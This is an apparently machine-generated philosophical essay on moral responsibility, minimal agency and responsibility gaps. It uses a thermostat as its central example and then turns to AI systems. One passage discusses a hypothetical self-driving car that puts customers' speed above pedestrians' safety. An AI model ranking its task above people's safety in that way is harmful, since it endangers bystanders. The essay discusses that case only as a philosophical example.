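# Minimal agency, moral competence and the responsibility gap: from the thermostat to AI agents

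## Agents, causes and bearers of blame

Someone is morally responsible for what happened if others may fittingly praise them, blame them or ask them to justify it. Philosophers have studied moral responsibility mainly in adult humans, and for a long time mainly as part of the debate about free will. Machines that sense their surroundings and act without a person at the controls raise a different problem, because they can do harm but seem to be the wrong sort of thing to blame. A household thermostat is about the simplest machine of this kind. Suppose a thermostat's sensor sticks at twenty degrees on a January night. The boiler never turns on, and the family wakes to a freezing house and a burst pipe.

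The family can now ask what caused the cold, whether anything in the house acted, who is to blame, and who must pay the plumber. People confuse these questions, partly because they use the word "responsible" in answering nearly all of them, but here the answers differ. The stuck sensor caused the cold. Whether the thermostat acted depends on what an agent is, and some philosophers' definitions include a working thermostat. Nobody is to blame so far, though it may turn out that an installer, for instance, skipped the final test. Whoever has to pay the plumber may have neither caused the failure nor done anything wrong.

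Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it brought that outcome about. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of unusually heavy spring rain, which is responsible for an increase in vegetation. The rain is neither answerable nor legally liable for that increase.

Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise, blame or a demand for justification over an outcome. It can occur where the other sorts of responsibility are missing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a woman sees someone drowning and refuses to help. She did not put the swimmer in the water, and under the law of many countries she commits no offence, yet we may well blame her. (Some philosophers would count her failure to help among the causes of the death. In the ordinary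 sense, the water killed him.)

Legal responsibility means being liable by law to a penalty or a duty to pay. A landlord whose lease makes her responsible for the heating may have to pay for her tenants' hotel room even if a factory defect broke the thermostat and she had it serviced every autumn. When the law imposes a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, lawyers call this strict liability.

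Knowing who caused an outcome is therefore not enough to establish who is to blame for it. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives two examples. A young child can cause an outcome but is not to blame for it, because young children lack the general powers that make someone a candidate for blame. An adult who has those powers may flip a switch and set off an explosion, but she is not to blame if she had no reason to expect it.

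### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she meets two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The control condition requires that she had suitable control over what happened, and the epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what was at stake. People who make everyday excuses deny that they met one or the other. Someone who knocks over a vase and says "I was pushed" denies control, because she did not direct her body into the vase. Someone who says "I could not have known" concedes control but denies that she met the epistemic condition.

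It is hard to say exactly what a person must know to be blamed for an act. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on the wall of a gym and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing. He might also have known that it starts the treadmill but not realised that anyone would get hurt, or not believed that he had any alternative. Some philosophers think John must also believe that he is doing wrong. Others think he need only be aware of what makes the act wrong, namely that it will injure Mary, even if he does not believe it is wrong. The disagreement matters for any agent that can list the harms an act will do but may not understand why they count against it.

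A second dispute is about how specific the foresight must be. On the strict view, John is to blame for the broken arm only if he believed that kind of injury might result, while on the looser view it is enough that he expected somebody to get hurt. The strict view would excuse nearly all designers and operators of complicated machines, because they seldom foresee the particular accident that occurs.

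Ignorance does not always excuse. John may have thrown away the operating booklet unread when the gym hired him, or walked past a sign warning that the button activates the treadmill. Most philosophers would then say that his ignorance is his own fault and does not fully excuse him. Michael Zimmerman and others extend this reasoning, arguing that ignorance is culpable only when it results from an earlier lapse, and that the lapse is culpable only when the person committed it in full awareness. If so, many careless people are blameless, since carelessness is a matter of not thinking. Opponents of this view point to a babysitter who forgets that a child has an allergy and serves her the wrong food. The babysitter was not thinking about the allergy at the time, but she still seems to be at fault. The phrase "should have known" fits the opponents' view, because it covers what a person was in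 a position to realise as well as what she was actually thinking.

Blame is harder to assign in accidents with real machines than in the case of John's button. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for radiation treatment, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing include software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she missed the one occasion when the machine was about to deliver an overdose. She, the programmers, the testers and the managers all had some control and some knowledge. Nancy Leveson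 and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to place the blame on any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Several of the people involved could have acted differently, so the problem does not imply that everyone was innocent.

### Excuse and exemption

Control and knowledge are conditions on a particular act. They presuppose that the agent is the kind of being from whom we can expect decent conduct at all. The most influential account of that presupposition is in Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), whose stated topic is determinism, the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Some of Strawson's contemporaries defended blame and punishment against that thesis by arguing that both are useful because they steer people's behaviour. Strawson thought this defence left out something vital, which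 he looked for in ordinary feelings.

If someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way, if at all. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness, hurt feelings and similar responses reactive attitudes. They are reactions to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show in what they do, and they rest on a demand that others treat us with some degree of regard. We make the same demand on behalf of third parties, which is why we feel indignation when strangers are wronged, and we make it of ourselves, which is why we feel guilt.

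To take the opposite stance, the objective attitude, is to see someone as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid. This attitude allows fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. If you view someone this way, Strawson wrote, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". You can talk to him, and even negotiate, but you can only pretend to reason with him.

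Strawson used the contrast to sort the pleas that people offer when harm has occurred. Someone who says "He didn't know", "He was pushed" or "They left him no alternative" is asking us to drop our resentment over this injury, but still to see the man as a responsible adult who owes us regard and did not fail to show it. Someone who says "He's only a child", or that he is severely deranged, is asking us not to demand regard from him, for a time or for good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gary Watson later supplied the terms that philosophers now use: "excuses" for pleas about a single act and "exemptions" for pleas about the agent as a whole.

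Excuses and exemptions require different evidence. To test an excuse, we examine the event, for instance whether the installer had a wiring diagram and whether it was wrong. To test an exemption, we examine what the agent can do in general, including on occasions when nothing went wrong. The claim that AI systems cannot be blamed for anything is a claim of exemption, so no single accident report could establish it.

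The line is less sharp than these labels imply, and Strawson called his own dichotomy crude. We can take the objective attitude towards a normal colleague, as a matter of policy or to escape the strain of dealing with her, without making her any less responsible. Young children fall in between. Their parents have to treat them partly as objects of training and partly as partners in a moral relationship, and punishing them is partly a rehearsal for genuine punishment. The balance shifts as they grow.

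A more serious worry is that the account may depend too much on how people happen to feel. On one reading of Strawson, there are no facts about responsibility independent of our practice of resenting and forgiving. Critics object that this would place every community's habits of blame beyond criticism. People shout at printers, and a society might come to sincerely resent its robots, but neither reaction would show that the machine deserved it. I think R. Jay Wallace's reply avoids most of this problem.

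He accepts that facts about responsibility depend on our practice of holding people responsible, but argues that a commitment to fairness organises that practice. We can therefore always ask whether it is fair to hold a particular agent to a particular demand.

### Three aspects of responsibility

Blame is only one of the things we do when we hold someone responsible. Suppose that a manager ridicules a trainee in front of a client. Her colleagues may conclude that she is a cruel person, they may ask her what she thought she was doing, and the trainee may resent her. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that these responses belong to distinct conceptions of responsibility:

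- Attributability: the act expresses who the agent is, her character or her deeper commitments.
- Answerability: others can ask the agent for her reasons and assess them.
- Accountability: others can blame the agent for the regard she failed to show.

The three usually go together in a healthy adult, but they can occur separately. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discussion of *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker's later book on the subject, an agent may be capable of one quality of will but not another, and so be an appropriate target for only some of these responses. Watson had already described such a case, a man whose brutal upbringing made it overwhelmingly difficult for him to develop any respect for the standards he violates. His cruelty is his own and shows what he is like, but whether we may fairly hold him to account for it is a separate question.

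Smith (2012) rejects the division and defends a unified account in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, a paper on weapons that select their own targets, Himmelreich (2019) uses the same vocabulary but speaks of three aspects of responsibility and stays neutral on whether they are separate kinds. He also insists that answerability without blame is serious, since a person who is answerable for a harm has to explain herself and perhaps apologise. This leaves a position between guilt and innocence for people who deploy a machine and did not intend what it did.

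### Minimal agents and moral agents

An agent, in the sense used here, need not be a candidate for blame. An intentional agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on both. Himmelreich calls intentional agents "merely minimal agents" if they can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for what they do. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, adopts the term and contrasts these agents with "moral agents", who have the capacities that responsibility requires. His standard example of a moral agent is a psychologically normal adult human being, and his standard examples of minimal agents are non-human animals and human children.

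A dog that sees an unfamiliar postman, wants him off the path and bites him has acted, and it has caused the wound. We may muzzle or train the dog, but we do not ask it to justify itself. If its owner knew its temper and left the gate open, she is morally responsible for the bite. If a burglar broke the lock, she may not be, though in some places she will still be legally liable.

Minimal agents differ greatly. Unlike a hen, a seven-year-old can plan, promise and feel ashamed. The child is also becoming a moral agent, which is why adults sometimes scold her in earnest. Himmelreich also counts groups, such as companies, as plausible minimal agents, but notes that other philosophers think some groups can bear responsibility themselves.

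Köhler and Himmelreich both explicitly assume that the AI systems of their day are minimal agents. Köhler does not say which capacities moral agency requires, because philosophers disagree about this, and he allows that a future AI system might have them. He sets that possibility aside because, if a machine were a moral agent, we could think about its responsibility just as we think about an adult's. The hard cases are those in which a machine acts but is not a moral agent. They may leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is fully responsible although a person who had done the same would be. Himmelreich points out that a flood leaves no such gap, because it is not an agent of any kind. Whether a thermostat is a minimal agent, like a dog, or no agent at all, like a flood, depends on how little it takes to have a goal and act on it.

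## How a working thermostat can count as a minimal agent

A thermostat compares a sensor's temperature reading with a setting. One set to 20 °C might turn the boiler on when the reading is 19.5 or lower, and off when it is 20.5 or higher. Between those readings it leaves the boiler as it was. Engineers build in this gap because a thermostat that switched at exactly 20 would turn the boiler on and off every few moments.

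A thermostat turns a boiler on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. The room loses one degree an hour and the boiler adds three, so the room takes an hour to cool and, at a net gain of two degrees an hour, thirty minutes to warm up again. The boiler therefore runs for a third of the time. If somebody opens a window and the room starts losing two degrees an hour, it cools in half an hour and takes an hour to warm up, so the boiler runs for two thirds of the time. The room stays within half a degree of 20 in both cases, although no part of the device detects windows. If the room lost more than three degrees an hour, it would get colder even with the boiler running constantly.

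Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that a departure from the target causes a change that reduces the departure. A heater on a timer has no such feedback. It might keep the same room near 20 degrees in mild weather, but it would run for the same hours with the window open.

### List and Pettit's three conditions

Christian List and Philip Pettit are philosophers who have argued that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right. Their argument needs a definition of agency that does not mention brains. As List (2021) states it in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent meets at least three conditions:

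- Representation: it has states that encode how things are.
- Motivation: it has states that encode how it would like things to be.
- Action: it can act on its environment on the basis of both.

*Can Groups Be Agents?* (Kang, 2015) gives List and Pettit's (2011) version, in which an agent must intervene suitably whenever its environment fails to match what it is motivated to bring about. A thermostat comes close to fitting this description. Its sensor represents the room's current temperature, its setting represents the target temperature, and its switch acts on the difference. The sensor can be wrong, as a representation can, even if "representation" may sound too grand a word for it. If the sensor sticks at 20°C on a freezing night, the thermostat operates as if the room were warm.

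List and Pettit's own example is a small robot on a table, which Pettit (2023) describes in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's one goal is to set objects upright. Its receptors scan the tabletop for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side. When it detects one, it moves over on its wheels, grasps the object and levers it up, adjusting for its size, shape, distance and direction. It can fail in representation, if bad lighting causes it to mislocate a bottle, or in action, if it locates the bottle correctly but knocks it off the edge.

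The robot is hardly more intelligent than a thermostat, but it is more flexible, and Pettit thinks flexibility matters. He finds it implausible to call a sunflower an agent, even though it reliably turns to face the sun, because an agent must be able to pursue its goal through more significant changes in its circumstances than a change in the angle of the sun. A thermostat copes with open windows, frost and a room full of guests, but only because it registers them all as changes in temperature, and it has only two responses. In this respect it is closer to the sunflower than to the robot. List is also cautious, suggesting that some of the weaker AI systems are best viewed as advanced tools. A thermostat therefore satisfies the wording of the three conditions, but it may lack the flexibility that Pettit thinks they imply.

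### Purpose, belief and the intentional stance

Other writers have been more willing to count simple machines as agents. The idea that a feedback loop is enough for purpose goes back to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that reduces the difference between the current state and a goal.

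Rosenblueth and his co-authors wanted to make "purpose" a respectable scientific word, and they defined it by what an object does. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock has no purpose in this sense, because its hands do not move towards any final condition. Nor does a gun, since it can be fired at random as easily as at a target. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does have a purpose, because signals from the target correct its course until it hits, so the goal is part of how it works. A thermostat also meets this definition, but it lacks the prediction that the same paper assigns to more complex behaviour, such as a cat running to where a mouse is going to be.

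John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to thermostats. When the philosopher John Searle asked him which beliefs his own thermostat had, McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle tells this story as his favourite among the exaggerated claims made for computers, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

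In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy held that ascribing beliefs to a machine is sometimes correct "if done conservatively", and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and he gave it no opinions about anything beyond the temperature. He used it because it is simple enough to show what the ascription involves. Ascribing beliefs is more useful for larger programs. We may have a program's full text but be unable to observe its state at a given moment, and simulating it may be a billion times too slow. It may then be easier to say what the program believes and wants. McCarthy also noticed that manufacturers already talk this way. The instructions for an electric blanket warned that a control left on a cold windowsill would "think" the whole room was cold and overheat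 the bed.

Daniel Dennett turned this kind of usefulness into a test of agency. *Redundant Group Agency* (Moen 2019) explains the three ways of predicting a system that Dennett distinguished. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of nature and the system's material make-up, and the design stance when we assume that the system will do what its maker built it to do. We take the intentional stance when we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. A person playing chess against a computer more or less has to take the intentional stance, because working out the next move from the circuits would be hopeless. Dennett, as quoted by List, counts a system as intentional if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

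Whether a thermostat qualifies as a minimal agent depends on how strictly we interpret "usefully". Moen reads Dennett as holding that the intentional stance is justified only if it gives us predictive power that no other strategy can. By that standard a thermostat fails, since anyone who knows its two switching temperatures can predict everything it will do. But in *True Believers* (1981), Dennett himself was willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, and then asked what would change if engineers improved it.

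Dennett began by pointing out how little ties the simple thermostat to heat. If the same box were connected to a float in a water tank, it would regulate the water level with no change to its inner workings. Its "belief" that the room is too cold would become a belief about water. He then imagined a thermostat with eyes to recognise shivering occupants, ears so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough knowledge of geography to infer from being in Winnipeg in December that the weather is probably cold. It also buys fuel from the cheapest dealer and checks the draught-proofing. Nobody could connect this thermostat to a water tank and expect it to work. Its states fit only one kind of environment, and for Dennett this growing fit makes it right to say that they are about that environment. He found no point in this process where real representation begins. If he is right, the simple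 thermostat differs from a believer in degree, though the difference is enormous.

By the 1990s, software companies were calling all sorts of programs "agents", which gave computer scientists a practical reason to distinguish agents from other programs. In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1996) defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition because the heat it turns on changes what its sensor detects, whereas the salaries a payroll program prints do not normally change its next input. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat is an agent and put it at the bottom of their scale, with humans and some animals at the top.

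### Why interpretability is only evidence

Dennett thinks that something is an agent if treating it as one works well enough. List thinks instead that being an agent consists in meeting the three conditions, and that our success in interpreting a system as an agent is good evidence that it meets them. He calls his own view realist and Dennett's interpretivist.

The heater on a timer contains no state that varies with the temperature, so it fails the representation condition and is not an agent on List's account. But suppose the family sets the timer so well that for a month the heater comes on just when the room gets cold. A guest who did not know about the timer might say that the heater wants the room at 20 degrees, and all his predictions would come true. He could discover that this evidence was misleading by opening a window or removing the cover. An interpretivist can reply that the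 guest's predictions would have failed in other conditions, and that a good test must include them. The two sides will then agree about most actual machines, but they will still disagree about whether agency ultimately depends on the pattern in the behaviour or on the internal states that produce it.

List's view also applies to machines whose behaviour resembles ours. If a program writes "I want to finish this task", we still have to find out whether any state in it plays the role of a goal. In a thermostat, we can check by looking at the parts. One tracks the temperature, another holds the target, and the wiring connects both to the boiler.

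### Whose reasons, and whose good?

Franklin and Graesser required an agent to pursue "its own agenda". Stricter philosophers doubt that a thermostat has one, because the family that uses it chose the target of 20 degrees and an engineer decided how the device would maintain that temperature.

Fred Dretske developed this doubt in *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) and earlier work. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a strip made of two metals bends as the room cools and closes an electrical contact. The bend both indicates the temperature and turns on the boiler. Dretske asked whether the boiler comes on *because* the bend indicates the temperature. In one sense it does, because an engineer knew what the bend indicated and connected the strip to the boiler for that reason. But then the meaning of the bend explains what the engineer did. Once connected, the strip would close the contact just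 as reliably if its bending indicated nothing, so the thermostat acts for its designer's reason rather than one of its own.

Dretske thought that learning changes this. A bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, gets sick, and from then on avoids anything that looks like a monarch. The bird's own experience, not a designer, connected the sight of those wings to avoidance, so what its perception indicates helps explain what it does. Dung draws on Dretske in *Understanding Artificial Agency* to make a similar point about artificial systems, arguing that the more of a system's behaviour is innate, the more its designer still controls it. Dung adds that some innate knowledge is harmless. Cats are born with plenty of it, but they also acquire new preferences over their lives.

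An ordinary thermostat fails Dretske's criterion because it has no history of learning. Oddly, if an engineer copied the inner wiring of a machine that had learned its behaviour into a new machine, the copy would behave exactly like the original but, by this criterion, would at first have no reasons of its own. That distinction doesn't help predict what a machine will do next, but it is more relevant to deciding whether to trace a machine's conduct back to its maker.

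In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde instead require an agent to be an individual that marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity, to be a source of its interactions with those surroundings, and to have its own norms by which those interactions can go well or badly. Their model is a living cell such as a bacterium, which takes in sugar, uses it to rebuild its membrane and the machinery that finds sugar, and dies if it stops. Swimming towards sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, regardless of what anyone else thinks.

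A thermostat fails the individuality condition. It does not make or repair its own parts, and it is a separate object only because a factory put a case around it. It also fails the condition about norms. A freezing house is bad for the family and the pipes, but does not affect whether the thermostat continues to exist. If the family turned the setting down to 5 degrees, the thermostat would regulate to that target just as it did to the old one. It arguably meets the condition about being a source of its interactions, because it switches the boiler without anyone's help, though the room's temperature triggers every switch.

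In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) apply a similar view to computers. They grant basic agency to a bacterium, because it continually adjusts itself to stay alive, but deny it to existing AI systems, because those systems optimise goals that people specified in advance. A strict account that excludes the thermostat may therefore also exclude far more capable machines.

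Requiring agents to maintain themselves rules out too much if the word "agent" is meant to pick out things that pursue goals effectively. A company does not metabolise, and a machine can pursue a goal ingeniously without having any stake in its own survival. People do not always act to preserve themselves either, as a hunger striker shows. Self-maintenance explains why things can be good or bad *for* an organism, but it is less clear why a system without it could not represent its surroundings, have a goal, and act on both, which is all that intentional agency requires in List's sense.

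### Agency in degrees

These disagreements are easier to handle if agency is not all or nothing. Dung proposes to describe each system by its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: it seeks out certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them. At a higher level, it calculates the expected value of possible actions and picks the best.
- Autonomy: it starts behaving without anyone's prompting. At a higher level, it relies on what it has learned more than on what its designer put in.
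- Efficacy: it affects the world without another agent as a go-between.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another in order to reach a later goal, and it has learned that some outcomes are useful as steps towards others.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Dung proposes that a system does so if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them, and leaves open whether there are other ways to qualify.

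Dung counts bacteria and a chess engine as minimally goal-directed, but not a pocket calculator, which has no state it keeps returning to. The definitions apply to all five dimensions as follows.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal: holds the room near 20 °C | Minimal: avoids harmful substances | Present: compares the value of possible moves |
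| Autonomy | Minimal: needs no prompting, but does not learn | Minimal: moves by itself | Low if it only answers an opponent's moves; higher if it learned to play |
| Efficacy | Present: heats a real room with nobody's help | Present: changes its surroundings directly | Low: acts on a virtual board |
| Planning | None | None | Looks many moves ahead, but counts only if it learned what is useful |
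| Intentionality | None | None | Probably none: does not reflect on its reasons |

The thermostat does better than the chess program on efficacy and much worse on planning. Dung accepts such results and says it need not be meaningful to ask which of two systems has "more" agency. Rating each dimension separately describes systems better. But a responsibility gap, as Himmelreich defines it, requires that a minimal agent did the harm, so anyone looking for such gaps must still decide how much of each dimension is enough for minimal agency.

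Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, try to set a lower limit for agency by sorting systems into three classes according to how they process information. A Class I system has no memory, and its output depends only on the present input, apart from noise and changes unrelated to that input. A Class II system also has an internal state that carries traces of past inputs, but the rule by which it responds never changes. In a Class III system, the rule itself changes as a result of what the system has done. If T is the rule and R the response, the next rule is a function of both: T(t+1) = G(T(t), R(t)). Kagan and colleagues argue that belonging to Class III is necessary for agency but not sufficient.

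Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are feedback controllers, in Class II. The family's thermostat belongs in Class II. At exactly 20 degrees its boiler may be on or off, depending on whether the room last touched 19.5 or 20.5, so the device stores one bit of information about the past. Its output plotted against the temperature as the room warms and cools forms a loop, which Kagan and colleagues treat as a sign of memory. Their simulated thermostat produces no loop, but it is a poor model of the family's thermostat because a fixed timing signal flips its switch whatever the input. Placing the family's thermostat in Class II does not make it a candidate for agency, since its rule stays the same however often it runs.

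Class III is not a demanding standard, however. Kagan and colleagues' example of a system that reaches it is a simulated electrical component that slowly adjusts its sensitivity in response to its recent activity. A thermostat that revised its switching temperatures according to how far it overshot the day before would seem to fit the equation too. The hierarchy therefore lets us rule systems out by measurement, which none of the other accounts does, but passing does not show that a system has a goal.

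### What the thermostat is responsible for

Whether or not the thermostat is an agent, it affects the temperature of the room. While it works, the room stays near 20 degrees on a January night. If someone disconnects it while the boiler is off, the room is freezing by morning. Barandiaran and his co-authors can accept this as readily as McCarthy can, because a thing can make a difference to an outcome without having a self, a belief or a reason. The thermostat is causally responsible for the warmth of the room, as spring rain is for the growth of plants. If it is also a minimal agent, it brings the warmth about by pursuing a goal, which rain does not do. But even those who grant the thermostat beliefs give it only beliefs about heating a room, which does not yet settle whether anyone could fittingly blame it for a cold night.

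## Why a broken thermostat is repaired and not condemned

A thermostat can leave a house cold because it misreads the temperature, fails to act on a correct reading, or has the wrong target temperature. These failures correspond to List's three conditions for agency. Each needs a different repair and is a different person's responsibility.

### Three cold houses

Suppose a family sets its thermostat to 20 °C, but the sensor reads three degrees too high. The thermostat turns the boiler on at a reading of 19.5, when the room is really at 16.5, and turns it off when the room is really at 17.5. It keeps the room near 17 as steadily as it would have kept it near 20, so the family may take weeks to notice. The fault is in the thermostat's representation of the temperature, and it can be fixed by recalibrating the sensor, or by moving it if it hangs above a radiator. If anybody is to blame, it is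 probably whoever calibrated the sensor at the factory or chose that spot on the wall.

In another house the sensor is accurate, but the relay, the switch that passes the thermostat's signal to the boiler, has stuck open. The action has failed, because the thermostat keeps signalling for heat but the boiler doesn't start. If the room loses one degree an hour, it falls from 20 degrees at eleven in the evening to 12 by seven in the morning. An electrician has to replace the relay, and the family might complain to the manufacturer, or to the landlord who ignored their warning about it in October.

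In the last house, the thermostat isn't broken. The owner turned the setting down to 12 before a holiday and forgot to turn it up again when she came home. The thermostat lets the room cool to 11.5 and then holds it near 12. It has a goal, but not the one its owner now wants. Turning the dial fixes the problem, and the person to ask about it is the owner, or perhaps the designer if the display made the holiday setting look like the normal one.

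To find out which of these has happened, the family has to compare the reading with another thermometer, test the relay and look at the dial. We look for similar breakdowns when people do harm. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong dose may have misread the chart, her hand may have slipped on the pump, or a doctor may have written down the wrong figure. Even when we know which it was, we can still ask whether she should have checked, and whether she cared enough to. After finding a stuck relay, we have no such questions to ask about the thermostat, though we may still have some about people.

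### Malfunction and wrongdoing

We use the word "ought" of both devices and people, but in different senses. When we say the boiler ought to be on by now, we mean it isn't serving its purpose. We are applying a functional norm, a standard based on the purpose that a device's makers and users give it. When we say you ought to have visited your mother in hospital, we mean you owed her a visit. Here we are applying a moral norm, a standard based on what an agent owes others, whether or not anybody gave her the job.

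A device can work perfectly while someone uses it to do wrong. If a prison governor sets the thermostat to 8 degrees to make the prisoners suffer, and it holds the cells at 8 degrees, it is not faulty. A malfunction can also do good. Suppose a relay sticks open and keeps the boiler off on a night when its blocked flue would have filled the house with carbon monoxide. The relay has saved the family's lives, but it is still broken, and nobody owes it thanks.

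People can fall short of functional norms too. A getaway driver who stalls the car is bad at his job, but stalling it does not make him a worse person. Moral norms also apply to the driver, who should not be helping to rob a bank. They do not apply to the thermostat, and the distinction between functional and moral norms does not explain why. A thermostat is arguably a minimal agent, and if it acts on a goal, we need a reason not to judge its actions as we judge the driver's.

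### Ill will, understanding, communication and fairness

Strawson's account of resentment suggests that we don't condemn a broken thermostat because a stuck relay expresses neither ill will nor indifference. The claim about indifference needs more explanation, since a thermostat has no concern for anyone. Suppose a housemate knows that you have pneumonia and turns the heating off because it never crosses his mind that you matter. He bears you no malice, but you resent his lack of concern. If a lack of concern were enough for blame, the thermostat would be blameworthy too. Strawson's explanation therefore works only if we add that disregard requires a capacity for regard, which the thermostat lacks.

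This addition matters for more complicated machines. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its customers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. That ranking resembles disregard far more than a stuck relay does. Whether it is disregard seems to depend on whether the car has any grasp of why a pedestrian's safety matters, or only a number attached to collisions.

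This suggests that the thermostat is exempt because it cannot grasp a moral reason. If a baby will get dangerously cold, that is a reason to heat her room. To act on that reason, an agent must represent the baby's condition and treat it as a reason to heat the room. The thermostat represents only the temperature. It would heat an empty room just as promptly, and let the baby freeze if somebody set it to 5 degrees. The same explanation covers dogs and very young children, who can represent much more than a temperature but do not understand what they owe others.

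Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that this sets the standard higher than our practices do. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but stays at a sports bar to finish watching a match. His friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment cannot be what made it wrong. But the resentment is unpleasant for the man, which gives him a further, non-moral reason to keep his promises. He can respond to that unpleasant experience without understanding why promises matter. Gogoshin concludes that our practices require only sensitivity to approval and disapproval, and that a robot that reliably followed moral rules could be responsible enough to belong to the moral community.

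Gogoshin may well be right about how blame usually changes people, but that does not show that sensitivity to disapproval is enough to make blame fitting. A well-trained guide dog reliably keeps its owner out of traffic and is very sensitive to a sharp word, but if it leads him into the road, we retrain it without thinking that it has betrayed him.

Another explanation treats blame as a message. When the friend reproaches the man from the bar, he is asking for an acknowledgement and perhaps an apology. Himma (2009), in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, holds that it is rational to praise or censure only beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. A thermostat cannot feel shame or understand a reproach.

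An obvious difficulty for the communicative account is that we blame people who will never receive the message. Altehenger and Menges give the examples of American slaveholders, who are dead, and of a cruel dictator who will never learn of our protest. But the slaveholders and the dictator are the kind of being that could have understood blame, so it makes sense to ask them "how could you?" even if they never hear it. The account can therefore require that the target be able to understand blame without requiring that the blame reach them. Receiving and producing words is not enough for this understanding. If an engineer gave the thermostat a microphone and a recorded apology, it still would not understand what it was apologising for.

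A fourth explanation is that blame would be unfair because the thermostat had no real chance to do better. It could have done otherwise in a thin sense, since it would have switched the boiler on if the reading had been lower, but the baby being cold could not have been its reason for doing so. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) extend this point to all robots, arguing that a product of engineering cannot have the sort of autonomy that moral responsibility requires.

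However, blaming a thermostat does not seem unfair to anyone. According to Altehenger and Menges, blaming a person who does not deserve it is wrong largely because blame harms her. They doubt that blame can harm current or near-future AI systems, which plausibly have no painful experiences, no desires that blame would generally frustrate, and no clear interests or quality of life. This applies even more clearly to a thermostat. Fairness is a good reason not to scold a toddler who spills her milk, but it does not explain why scolding a thermostat is silly.

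The thermostat's lack of moral understanding explains more than the accounts based on ill will and communication, both of which depend on it. An agent without moral understanding can neither disregard somebody's claims nor take in a reproach. This explanation doesn't settle how to treat a machine that can describe a moral reason in detail.

### Blame as a way of changing conduct

Consequentialists about blame explain the difference between repairing and condemning without mentioning desert or understanding. On their view, blame is a tool for changing what people do, and we should use it where it works. Scolding may make a thoughtful driver slow down, but it has no effect on a broken thermostat, which can be fixed by replacing a relay. This view also implies that we might have less reason to scold people if a similar repair could make them kinder.

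Suppose a thermostat can learn from a button marked "too cold", and each press raises both of its switching temperatures by half a degree. The family with the faulty sensor presses the button on six cold mornings. The thermostat now turns the boiler on at a reading of 22.5 degrees and off at 23.5. Because the sensor reads three degrees too high, the true temperatures are 19.5 and 20.5, so the room is back at 20 degrees although nobody has opened the case.

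In the house with the stuck relay, the same six presses achieve nothing, because the boiler never receives the signal. They may also do harm. Once the electrician replaces the relay, the thermostat will heat the house to 23 degrees, because it has learned from the presses to correct an error it never made. A consequentialist can therefore explain why we accept excuses. Penalising an agent for something it could not control does no good and may change conduct that was fine.

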